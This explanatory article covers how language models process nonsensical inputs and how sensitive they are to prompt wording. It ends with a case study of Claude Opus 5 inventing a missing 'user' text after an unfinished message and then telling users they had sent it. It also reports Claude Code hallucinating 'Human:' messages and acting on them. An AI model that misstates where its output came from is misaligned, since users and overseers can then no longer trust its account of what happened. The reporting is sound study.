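# How far people can predict or control language models given nonsensical inputs

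## Tokens, activations and what makes an input nonsense to a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training, and people direct them by writing prompts, which the model responds to. A nonsensical input is a prompt with no usable message for a human reader, such as half a sentence, one word repeated four hundred times, or a line of random characters. Some of these inputs come from typing mistakes and faulty software, and others from researchers and attackers who want to see what happens. How far people can predict or change what a model does with a text is a question about every prompt, but nonsensical ones raise it more sharply. Developers design the training, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from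 the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, point out that this determines how a model learns, not what it learns.

How far people can predict or control a model's response to nonsense depends in large part on how the model turns text into a reply. A two-word message, "the hen", is enough to illustrate the steps.

### From letters to tokens

A model works on numbers, so a program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words or a few bytes) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which began as a way to compress data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to text. The method starts with a vocabulary of single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new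 symbol, and repeats. The final vocabulary is the starting characters plus one entry for each merge.

Suppose the text contains only the words "the" (five times), "then" (three times) and "hen" (twice). The pair h-e occurs ten times, t-h eight times and e-n five times, so the first merge creates "he". After that, "t" precedes "he" eight times and "he" precedes "n" five times, so the second merge creates "the". A third creates "then". If the procedure stops there, the vocabulary has seven entries, and "hen" has no token of its own even though it appears in the text. Ignoring the space, the message "the hen" becomes three tokens: "the", "he" and "n".

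The same rules turn "nethe" into "n", "e" and "the". A tokeniser that starts from bytes can encode any string, and nothing in the resulting list of numbers marks the text as meaningless. Real vocabularies have far more than seven entries. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives 128,256 for Llama-3.1-8B and 248,320 for Qwen3.8-27B.

The merge rules produce one standard token sequence for each text, but other sequences would usually decode to the same letters. For example, "t" and "he" also spell "the". These sequences are different inputs to the model, though a reader would see the same text. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merge that forms "rastructure" in Qwen's tokeniser, the word "Infrastructure" went from one token to three. The model had handled the word before, but it now failed tests in which it had to repeat, spell and count the letters of each vocabulary entry. However,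 Tang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models tolerated unusual splits and sometimes did better with them.

### Through the layers

For each token number, the model looks up an embedding, the learned vector that represents that token. The embedding doesn't depend on the neighbouring tokens, so "n" has the same embedding in "hen" as in "nethe". The model's layers then add the context.

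They do this through the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. If h₀ is the embedding and hₖ the vector after layer k, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attention(hₖ₋₁)

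hₖ = h′ₖ + MLP(h′ₖ)

The last vector is therefore the embedding plus everything the layers have added. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. The head scores how well one position's query matches another's key, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, uses them to mix the values, and adds the mixture to the stream. The stream at "n" begins with a vector for a single letter. A head that puts most of its weight on the preceding "he" can copy information from there to "n", and later layers can then treat the position as the end of a bird's name. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and, according to Barez and colleagues, often retrieves facts. Information in such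 models flows only from left to right, so later tokens cannot alter what the layers computed at "the".

### From scores to a reply

The model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for every entry in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, three candidates to follow "the hen" might have scores of 2 for "sat", 1 for "ran" and 0 for "flew". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

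The system then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "sat", and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, note that it returns the same string whenever the model and the context are the same. Greedy decoding also produces dull and repetitive text, so most systems draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. Before the softmax, the system divides the scores by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores in the example become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of "sat" rises to 0.87. A very high temperature makes all the candidates almost equally likely. The chosen token joins the input, and the calculation runs again for the next one, so one unlikely draw near the start can change the rest of the reply completely. Even a perfect forecaster who did not know the random draws could offer only a distribution over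 replies.

The same probabilities give a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability of the tokens, each given the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens) )

If a model gives each of four tokens a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing evenly among four options. At 0.001 each, the perplexity is 1,000. Because perplexity is an average, it can hide which tokens were unlikely. Three tokens at 0.5 and one at 0.001 give about 9.5, although the individual tokens would score 2 and 1,000. Perplexity also depends on how the tokeniser splits the text, as Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* warns, so scores from models with different tokenisers are hard to compare.

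### Base models and the chat template

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in enormous collections of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model is called a base model. Given "the hen", it will continue with a story, a recipe or a dictionary entry. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide post-training into instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with good responses, and preference alignment, which rewards the continuations that judges, usually human, preferred.

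An assistant still only continues a sequence of tokens. The chat template marks that sequence as a conversation by placing a fixed pattern of marker tokens around each message. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such markers as reserved vocabulary entries with a structural role and no linguistic content. In the Qwen family's format, when a user sends "the hen", the input begins with a start marker, the word "system", a line break, "You are a helpful assistant." and an end marker. Next come a start marker, the word "user", a line break, "the hen" and an end marker. The input ends with a start marker, the word "assistant" and a line break, and the model's continuation is the reply.

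The first block is the system prompt, which sets the model's role and tone and is normally hidden from the user. It can be far longer than the user's message. Jurafsky and Martin put the one for Claude Opus 4 at 1,700 words. If no system prompt is supplied, the software may add one. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows the template for Dream-7B, a model that generates text by filling in masked positions, and its tokeniser inserts the helpful-assistant sentence by default. A chat model given a two-word message therefore always processes more than those two words.

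Templates differ between models. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records entirely different marker sequences for the same role across model families. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers even though they share a base model, and using the wrong markers drastically reduces performance. If the marker that opens the assistant's reply is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. In the LessWrong thread *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, describe something similar. They report that while monitoring training runs on its own, the agent produced messages that began with "Human:" and then acted on them. One commenter plausibly suspects a fault in the markers, but this is a guess made without inspecting the model.

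The distinction between base and chat models is also not always sharp. The developers of PLaMo 2.0 included their chat separator token in the pretraining data, and the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) states that the model had some chat ability before post-training.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and steering

Activations are long lists of numbers, and a single number seldom has one meaning. Researchers often find that one neuron responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, so they look for features, which are directions in activation space that each appear to stand for one concept. If φ is a unit vector in such a direction and h is the activation vector, φ·h measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues require more than a correlation between a feature and a concept. Strengthening or suppressing the feature should also change the model's behaviour in the expected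 way. The idea that concepts correspond to straight directions is a hypothesis, and a weaker version of it holds only for some concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that finds features without researchers having to name them beforehand. It takes an activation vector, computes a strength for each of many thousands of candidate features, and rebuilds the vector as the sum of the features, each multiplied by its strength. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and the use of many features at once, so only a few are active on any given token. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, regard the method as particularly promising for separating concepts that a model stores on top of one another. Barez and colleagues are less optimistic, because many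 of the extracted features may play no causal part in the computation and a second SAE with a different random start may not find the same ones. An SAE trained on ordinary text may also fit the activations of nonsense badly.

Steering changes a model's activations during a run to change its output. For example, if a two-number activation vector is h = (3, 1) and a feature's direction is φ = (0.6, 0.8), the feature's strength is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Adding 2φ to h gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the strength to 4.6, while subtracting 2.6φ from h gives (1.44, −1.08) and brings the strength to zero. The operation is the same in a real model, where the vector has thousands of entries, and researchers have used it to make a model more or less likely to refuse requests. Even when steering along one direction works, the model may also represent refusal elsewhere. Steering that works on one model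 or task may fail on another.

### Kinds of nonsense

"Nonsense" covers several conditions that have little in common inside a model.

| Kind of input | Illustration | What makes it odd |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfinished message | "Can you also check the" | Ordinary words in ordinary order, with the object of the request missing |
| Barely learned token | "fortawesome", for some models | One vocabulary entry that the model handles badly, in a sentence that may be normal |
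| Repeated word | "hen" four hundred times | A familiar token in a quantity that ordinary prose never contains |
| Optimised gibberish | Word pieces and punctuation in no apparent order | A search program chose the tokens for their effect on a model's output |
| Shuffled or random input | "straw the sat hen on" | Real words without their order, or, with random tokens, no pattern at all |
| Grammatical sentence without meaning | "The hen's Tuesday persuaded every prime number." | Correct syntax, with meanings that do not combine |

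A text does not belong on this list just because it contains unknown words. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an examination question that asks how many daps equal 42 baps if 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. The answer is 40, which a solver can work out from the relations between the invented units.

A text can also be nonsense to a person but not to a model, or the reverse. A person judges a text by whether it describes something in a world they know. A model's response depends on the embeddings and patterns it learned in training, and learning to predict the next token doesn't ensure that these match human judgement on inputs unlike the training text (out-of-distribution inputs). The markers of a chat template look like clutter to a person, but a chat model relies on them to distinguish the speakers. Optimised gibberish looks like noise but can produce a specific output. Conversely,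 a person reads "fortawesome" as "fort awesome" with a space missing, but in an example from Tang and colleagues, the model described an icon library for the spaced version and a fort-building game for the unspaced one.

There is no single test for whether an input is nonsense to a model, and the possible tests can give different results for the same string. One is high perplexity, but this would wrongly flag a telephone number, whose digits are meaningful but hard to predict, and miss a word repeated three hundred times, because further repetitions are easy to predict. Another is failure at a simple task, such as repeating the input. A third is an activation pattern unlike any that ordinary text produces, which only someone with access to the model's internals can check.

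### Four questions, three actors

Predicting or controlling a model on such inputs can mean four things. Predicting the output means saying beforehand how the model will reply to "the hen", either word for word or at least in kind, such as a question back to the user or a fact about poultry. Predicting the activations means saying beforehand what numbers will appear at a given layer or, less ambitiously, which features will be active. Controlling the output means getting the model to give a chosen reply, by any method. Controlling the activations means setting them to chosen values.

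Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. A user who adds "Reply only with a question mark" may control the output without knowing anything about the activations. Steering sets an activation directly, but the reply can still be wrong. Barez and colleagues stress that even identifying a mechanism and confirming it by experiment does not automatically give reliable control of the behaviour. One reason is the "hydra effect", in which other parts of the network compensate for a disabled component.

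How far someone can predict or control a model also depends on their access to it. The user writes messages and sees replies. The operator, the business or person that deploys the model, writes the system prompt and can often set the temperature or filter inputs and outputs, but usually has no access to the weights, the learned numbers that define the model. The developer holds the weights and can record or alter any activation. Outside researchers can do the same when the developer has published the weights, as Meta did with Llama, but for many commercial models only the developer can. Some methods require an intermediate level of access. Tang and colleagues repair troublesome tokens by replacing their numbers with others that spell the same text, which changes neither the weights nor the activations directly but does require control over what passes from the tokeniser to the model.

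Having a model's weights lets people observe what it does with an input, which is different from predicting it. Up to the first random draw, a run of the model is ordinary arithmetic, and repeating it on the same input gives the same activations apart from small rounding differences. But the result is known only after the run, and it covers only that input. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the three tokens of "the hen" produce 393,216 values in the residual stream alone, and someone who has recorded them all may still not know what the model will do with "the hen the". Nobody can run every input in advance either, since a vocabulary of 128,256 entries allows about 10⁵¹ different sequences of ten tokens. Elhage and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic with full access to its models, wrote that creators as well as users routinely discover capabilities they had been unaware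 of, even years after training. Predicting an activation or a reply means stating it before the run, using a rule that is shorter than the run itself and holds for inputs nobody has tried. One such rule might be that a message that breaks off after "the" will get a question in return, and a few dozen trials are enough to put it in doubt.

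## What prompt writers assume, tested on ordinary prompts

People who write prompts already rely on such rules, many of which are published by the companies that develop the models. Prompt engineering is the practice of wording a prompt so that a model reliably gives the wanted output. Prompt engineers commonly assume that a model follows clear instructions, that words in a prompt carry roughly their human meaning, and that a small edit has a small effect. These assumptions are easiest to test on ordinary prompts, because many ordinary tasks have a right answer and a tester can count how often the model gives it.

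### What the guides advise

Developers are most open about the assumption that models follow clear instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* and Google's *Prompt design strategies* put it near the start of their advice, and OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* recommends very precise instructions for models that do not reason at length before answering.

Anthropic relies on the assumption about meaning when it recommends testing a prompt on a colleague who knows little about the task: "If they'd be confused, Claude will be too." Anthropic also advises writers to give reasons for their instructions. Instead of writing "NEVER use ellipses", they should explain that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and cannot pronounce ellipses. The reason helps only if the model connects the rule with its purpose much as a person would.

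Prompt writers assume that small edits have small effects whenever they correct a typing mistake in a tested prompt and don't test it again. None of the three companies claims this, and all three give warnings against relying on it. Google notes that rewordings with the same meaning often get different responses, and suggests trying variants such as "How do I bake a pie?" and "What's a good pie recipe?" Anthropic says that removing Markdown (symbols for headings, lists and bold type) from a prompt can reduce the Markdown in the reply. OpenAI warns that two dated versions of a model from the same family can respond differently to the same prompt. A different response may be just as good, though, so these warnings don't show how much an edit can worsen the responses.

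### Instructions for the wrong task

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested the assumptions about instructions and meaning by giving models instructions for the wrong task. The models were supposed to do natural language inference, or deciding whether one statement follows from another. For example, "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" does not follow from "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet".

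Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates that combined the two statements with other text. Some templates described the task properly ("Are we justified in saying that …?"). Others described a related task ("Can that be paraphrased as …?") or an unrelated one ("Is this a sports news?"). A fourth group inserted an irrelevant remark, such as one about boiling bonito flakes for stock, and a fifth added no words. The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million weights, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. They trained most of the models further on 4 to 256 labelled examples in a given template, then measured their accuracy on new pairs. GPT-3 instead received 16 examples in its prompt.

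The irrelevant remarks worked as well as the proper instructions, in every model and with any number of examples. Misleading instructions had no consistent effect. ALBERT did worse when the template described a related task than when it described an unrelated one. T0, a model whose earlier training included hundreds of handwritten prompts, did worse with the unrelated task, and GPT-3 did about equally well with both. Templates without added words usually did much worse than the rest.

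Trials without labelled examples give a clearer test of the instruction, because examples can teach a task whatever the instruction says. In these trials T0++, a version of T0 with more training, scored 78% with "Are we justified in saying …?" and also 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that checked the grammar would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ could therefore give the right answers even when the template asked a different question. On average, however, it did significantly better with proper instructions than with any other kind.

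Other details of the prompt had large effects. When Webson and Pavlick trained ALBERT on 32 examples with the labels "yes" and "no" swapped, its median accuracy was 22.2 points lower. Removing the quotation marks and question marks from the irrelevant templates also reduced the accuracy of ALBERT and T0 substantially, although those marks had made no sense there.

Webson and Pavlick reject the explanation that the models ignored the instructions, because every kind of template would then have produced the same accuracy. They accept that accuracy cannot measure understanding directly, since a person might understand a silly instruction and disregard it. A prompt writer can't conclude from a high score that the model followed the instruction. T0++ is an old model, and current assistants have had much more training in following instructions, so the scores are only of historical interest.

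### Formats with the same meaning

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, did the reverse. They kept the meaning of a prompt and changed only its formatting. They wrote a set of rules that generates equivalent formats by varying the capital letters, separators, spacing and numbering, so that "Passage: … Answer: …" might become "PASSAGE … ANSWER …". They then tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five worked examples in the prompt. For each task they calculated

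spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

The models included three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 and two versions of another open model, Falcon-7B. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, in LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more examples and instruction training did not remove the effect.

The spread depends only on the two most extreme formats and grows as researchers try more formats, so it overstates the risk of a single careless edit. When Sclar and colleagues tried 500 formats on each of 30 tasks, accuracy typically had a standard deviation of about 4 points. That is still enough to affect a comparison between models. When one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least two points with another format.

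Good formats were also hard to predict. If one format beat another in LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so in LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, when chance would be 50%. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) provides a dataset for predicting which slight rewordings of a prompt will work. The paper reports that models can write such rewordings but cannot judge which are the most effective.

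Sclar and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on LLaMA-2-7B's last-layer activations, taken just before the first word of the reply. It could tell which of ten formats a prompt had used with at least 98% accuracy on each of 31 tasks. When the activations were reduced to two summary numbers, tasks whose formats were easier to tell apart tended to have a larger spread in accuracy across formats, though the correlation was moderate (0.42 with one worked example and 0.56 with five). Someone with access to the activations might learn that a task is sensitive to formatting, but not which format to choose.

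### What the scoring contributes

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) asks whether prompt sensitivity is a defect of the models or a by-product of evaluation. Data from Sclar and colleagues suggest it is partly both. They scored answers in two ways. Prefix matching counts a reply as correct if it begins with the expected answer. Probability ranking ignores the written reply and checks whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the other permitted answers.

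In one task, the model had to classify a passage by the kind of stereotype it involved: gender, profession, race or religion. Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% under probability ranking but lowered it from 61.2% to 33.2% under prefix matching, so which format did better depended on the scoring method. The 4.3% is far below the 25% expected from choosing among the four labels at random.

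Prefix matching makes models look more sensitive than probability ranking does. It raised the median spread to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model, and low scores often came from replies that contained none of the permitted answers. A reply that began "The answer is race" would fail even if "race" were right. Probability ranking avoids this failure, but the median spread was still 7.5 points, so the scoring method cannot explain all of the sensitivity. However, probability ranking can also credit a model with an answer it would never have written.

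### One question in four versions

The pass mark matters too. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One question describes two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds and asks which energy difference would let a physicist distinguish them clearly. The options are 10⁻⁹, 10⁻¹¹, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴ electronvolts. The answer is 10⁻⁴, the only option larger than the blurring in energy that such short lifetimes cause.

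The formatted version of the prompt asked for the correct answer and told the model to reply in the form "The correct answer is …". The unformatted version left out the instruction about form. A polite version began "Please answer the following question", and a commanding one began "I order you to answer the following question". Meincke and colleagues asked each model every question 100 times in each version. The table shows the approximate share of the 198 questions that GPT-4o passed under three pass marks. The figures come from adding the reported margins over chance to the 25% chance rate.

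| Version | Right 100 times in 100 | Right at least 90 times | Right at least 51 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formatted | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| Unformatted | 22% | 30% | 46% |
| Polite | 24% | 31% | 45% |
| Commanding | 22% | 33% | 49% |

When a question counted as passed only if GPT-4o answered it correctly all 100 times, the formatted prompt did clearly better than the unformatted one, by 8.6 points in the direct comparison. When a simple majority of correct answers was enough, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The formatting line seems to have made GPT-4o more consistent without changing how many questions it usually got right. Meincke and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o did not significantly beat random guessing under the strictest standard, but their 25% baseline for guessing is odd. It fits only a guesser who picks one answer to a question and repeats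 it, since one who chose afresh each time would almost never be right 100 times in a row.

Politeness made almost no difference to GPT-4o on average, but it had large effects on some individual questions. On one question, the polite and commanding versions differed by 61 percentage points, and on another by 63 points in the opposite direction. With 100 attempts per version, gaps this large are very unlikely to be luck. Nothing in the wording of the two prompts explains why one should suit a particular question, and Meincke and colleagues offer no reason. They set the temperature to 0, which should in principle make a model always give the same answer, but the answers still varied between attempts, perhaps because of small rounding differences on the company's servers.

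### Whether newer models are steadier

It is unclear whether newer models are steadier. There are some signs of improvement among older models. When Sclar and colleagues tried 320 formats per task, the median spread was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 for LLaMA-2-70B, even though they scored GPT-3.5 by prefix matching, which usually gives larger spreads. But GPT-3.5 still had a spread of 56 points on its worst task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and neither is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Reasoning might make a model steadier by letting it restate the task, or less steady by adding steps at which runs can diverge. Similar experiments on the models of 2026 would be needed to find out.

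Developers' advice shows that sensitivity to prompts has changed, but not that it has disappeared. OpenAI reports that reasoning models do better than others with only high-level guidance, and its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that detailed instructions from older prompts can add noise or make answers mechanical. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did. Wording such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when…", once used to make a model use a tool often enough, may now make it use the tool too often. Anthropic suggests the plain "Use this tool when…", which asks for the same thing. It now publishes separate prompting pages for nine models or pairs of models, and advises operators to recheck a technique before using it on another model. The companies give no accuracy figures with this advice, so it cannot show how large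 the remaining effects are.

### The case for prompting as a craft

A prompt engineer can accept all of these results and carry on as before by treating prompt engineering as an empirical craft. On this view, practitioners try a prompt on a sample of realistic inputs and keep it if it works, and they don't need a theory about the model's internals. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* (2025) uses the word "craft", and OpenAI describes prompting as "a mix of art and science".

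The developers' advice fits this view. OpenAI advises operators to fix the exact version of the model and build a set of tests to rerun after every change. Google recommends repeating a test with the same settings to see how much the responses vary, and warns against small samples. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering overview* directs operators to guidance on defining success criteria, and adds that a better prompt is not the best remedy for every failed test. If a format loses ten points, a good test set will reveal this and the operator can choose another. Sclar and colleagues consider it valid for someone building a product to use a single format that works well enough.

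*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) distinguishes prompt engineering from "prompt science". A prompt engineer looks for the best prompt for one model, task and dataset, often without trying to understand why it works. A prompt scientist varies prompts to find regularities in how models behave, and makes claims that an experiment could refute. One such claim is that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on mathematics tests. People can discover rules like this without examining a model's internals, and a rule that also held for new models and tasks would count as prediction.

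Testing is a good way to deal with unpredictable prompts as long as later inputs resemble the sample. Suppose a shop tests its chatbot on 300 randomly chosen customer messages and finds no bad replies. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the shop can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But this rate is an average over the messages customers usually send. If one message in 1,000 breaks off mid-sentence, the chance that the sample contains no such message is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. The chatbot could fail on every broken message and still have an overall failure rate of only 0.1%, which is consistent with the test. An attacker can deliberately choose such inputs, however rare they are among ordinary messages.

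To predict results on inputs outside the sample, a prompt writer needs some reason to think they will behave like those inside it. One possible reason is that small edits have small effects, so results change gradually from one input to the next. Sclar and colleagues tested a similar assumption. They took sets of three formats, each one edit away from the last, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction at both steps. It did in about a third of the sets, which is the rate expected if the three accuracies were in random order. Some of this may be noise, since they measured each format on only 250 items and most single edits moved accuracy by less than five points. Even so, in these tidy prompts with ordinary words, whether one edit helped did not predict whether the next would.

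The shop could sensibly add broken messages to its test set, but it would then have to decide what counts as a good reply to "Can you also check the". Unlike a physics question, which has one correct option, a cut-off message could reasonably get a question back, a guess at the missing words or a summary of what the customer has asked so far. The colleague test does not help much with this choice. A colleague would certainly be confused by the message, so the shop can expect the model to be confused too, but it cannot use the test to predict what a confused model will write.

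## An unfinished message to Claude Opus 5, July 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (Willison, 2026). Within a week, users had found that if a message introduced some text but stopped at a dash before including it, the model might write the missing text itself. The best-known example was "see the below —". Opus 5 sometimes replied that nothing had arrived, as a colleague would. At other times it wrote a story, a mathematical proof or a conversation between a user and an assistant, and when users asked about this text, it told them that they had sent it.

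The evidence consists of informal user reports, mainly from *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a post with a long comment thread on the discussion forum LessWrong; the blog Austin's Nerdy Things (2026), whose author ran about 1,400 trials; and *What Claude saw below*, an essay by Luke Nicholls, a doctoral student in social psychology, on Tom Pollak's blog. None of these people had access to the model's internals, and many of the examples they published are the ones they found most striking. Nicholls, writing after 2 August, noted that Anthropic had made no public comment.

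### What the model wrote

When Nicholls first sent "see the below —", Opus 5 sensibly replied that no file, text or image had arrived. Nicholls pressed retry without changing the message, and Opus 5 wrote a short, accurate biography of Nicholls's late father, who co-created the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*. Nicholls recalled telling Claude only the father's name and profession, but the model could have learned the rest in pretraining.

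Nicholls then collected several hundred more replies, often after adding a few words that invited an inner monologue. The replies included a request to make a story about a duck "more mature and dark" and a journal's rejection letter for a study Nicholls had never conducted. Many used names and projects from Nicholls's saved memory, a set of notes about the user that Claude's website adds to the input. On LessWrong, one commenter posted an invented 28-turn conversation in which a user discusses a therapist's advice with an assistant.

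The wording of the promise affected the output in a fairly orderly way. The LessWrong poster got stories from "see the story below" and proofs, though not good ones, from "see the math proof below". The trick failed when the wording suggested an attached file. Users also saw the behaviour in Opus 4.8, the previous model, and one saw it in Fable, another Anthropic model.

When the LessWrong poster asked Claude why it had written something, it consistently answered that the text came from the user's prompt. Nicholls got the same answer every time and soon stopped asking. Two of the runs on Austin's Nerdy Things showed a similar confusion within a single reply. In one, Opus 5 invented a user's message about learning to make mooncakes for an 84-year-old grandmother. The message broke off at "Am I". Opus 5 then reasoned about it as if someone had sent it, guessed that the question was going to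 be "Am I being ridiculous?", and gave advice about the dough.

One LessWrong commenter warned that the behaviour could weaken the model's safeguards, and the two longer accounts disagree about whether it did.

### Who could reproduce it

Many people who tried the message saw nothing unusual. The LessWrong comments give these results:

| Setting | Reported result |
| --- | --- |
| claude.ai, low reasoning, "Quick answer" selected | No success |
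| claude.ai, different dash, low or medium reasoning, "Quick answer" not selected | Success about 70% of the time |
| claude.ai, memory off, also in incognito mode | No success in more than 30 tries |
| Anthropic's API, low reasoning (same user as the row above) | Success |
| OpenRouter, reasoning off, default system prompt | Success almost every time |

(An API lets software send messages to a model without going through a website, and OpenRouter is a service that passes such messages on to many companies' models.)

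Luck cannot explain the differences. If every attempt had a 70% chance of success, the probability of 30 failures in a row would be 0.3³⁰, or about 2 in 10¹⁶. Some difference between the setups must have mattered, but it can't be identified from the comments because users usually changed several things at once. The user who reached 70%, for example, had changed the dash and also stopped selecting "Quick answer". The advice to use one dash instead of another is also unclear, because the comment shows the same long dash for both. The website may have turned a pair of hyphens into a dash.

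The reasoning setting has no consistent effect in these reports, since users succeeded with reasoning off, low and medium. The account may matter more. One commenter compared accounts with the same type of subscription and concluded that some could not produce the behaviour, perhaps because Anthropic's servers handled their messages differently. Nicholls reports that many users failed with memory switched on, but Nicholls succeeded with it on and never found out why.

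The website also adds its own system prompt, which a direct API call lacks. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in this prompt changed how Opus 5 handled harmful requests, so the model can treat the same message differently on the website and through the API.

Some users thought that Anthropic had fixed the problem. One LessWrong commenter called it "patched" on claude.ai, where it had worked earlier, and Nicholls could not trigger it reliably in Opus 5 after 2 August, although Opus 4.8 still responded. A user could not distinguish a change to the model from a change to the website's system prompt or to the routing of messages.

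### Measurements with bare punctuation

The most systematic tests used a different message, consisting of only three hyphens. In Markdown, three hyphens on their own line produce a horizontal rule. According to the LessWrong version of *What Claude Saw Below*, users on X were already discussing variants of the problem on 27 July, two days before "see the below —" began to spread. One of them suspected that a row of dashes made the model treat the user's turn as unfinished. A 28 July post on Austin's Nerdy Things followed this up with the three-hyphen tests.

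The trials consisted of 649 calls through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, and 720 through Anthropic's API. Claude Opus 5 ran the trials and drafted the analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed the findings and rejected two. The author published the raw replies, so others can check the counts.

Ten identical messages of three hyphens got replies of between 17 and 4,867 tokens. The short ones asked what the user meant, and the long ones were essays, stories, technical specifications and invented interviews. The author also compared other brief messages by the average length of the reply:

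| Message | Function in Markdown | Mean reply (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `##` | Empty heading | 1,849 |
| Ten hyphens | Horizontal rule | 1,399 |
| `---` | Horizontal rule | 1,326 |
| `___` | Horizontal rule | 666 |
| `===` | None when alone | 464 |
| `***` | Horizontal rule | 254 |
| `1.`, `>`, `<hr>` and three others | Various | 84 to 223 |
| `--` | None | 96 |
| `-` | Empty list item | 91 |
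| hi | Ordinary word | 34 |

The table doesn't fully support the author's conclusion that valid Markdown triggers the behaviour because the model receives a correct fragment of a document and supplies the rest. Three equals signs have no function on their own but got fairly long replies, while "1." and ">", which are valid openings for a list and a quotation, did not. Three asterisks produce the same horizontal line as three hyphens, but replies to them averaged only 254 tokens. The comparison used 72 calls for at least 15 messages, or about five each, which is too few when replies to a single message vary in length by a factor of almost 300.

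The tests of the system prompt are more convincing. On Anthropic's API with no system prompt, three hyphens produced a document in 7 to 10 of every 12 calls. Adding "You are a helpful assistant." made little difference with reasoning off (9 of 12), and neither did turning reasoning on without a system prompt (10 of 12), but combining them reduced the number to 1 of 12. A single line stating that the model was chatting with a user through a messaging interface reduced it to 0 of 24. An operator could therefore control the behaviour with one sentence without knowing its cause, although 0 of 24 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%.

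The author infers that ordinary chatbots, which have system prompts, are safe from the problem. The LessWrong reports make this doubtful for "see the below —", because claude.ai has a long system prompt and users still got the behaviour there. A system prompt that prevents the problem for three hyphens may not prevent it for a message with words in it.

### Leaked prompts and faulty software

The replies at first looked to the LessWrong poster like other users' prompts, and many people came to the same conclusion. Some replies resembled private letters to Anthropic staff. If Claude's servers were mixing up conversations, the replies should contain details of strangers' lives, be written in those strangers' styles, and have no connection to the user's own message.

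Two observations are evidence against a leak. The replies Nicholls received contained details from Nicholls's own life, and even when the model wrote as a user, it used words typical of Claude, such as "load-bearing" and "genuinely". Nicholls admits that this can't disprove a leak but thinks one is extremely unlikely.

A test on Austin's Nerdy Things is stronger evidence. The author sent three hyphens followed by the line "layout: post", which imitates the block of settings at the top of a web page's source file. Replies began with "_id:", "_title:" or "_categories:", which extend the user's last word, "post", to "post_id:", "post_title:" or "post_categories:". Somebody else's message would not complete the user's word by chance.

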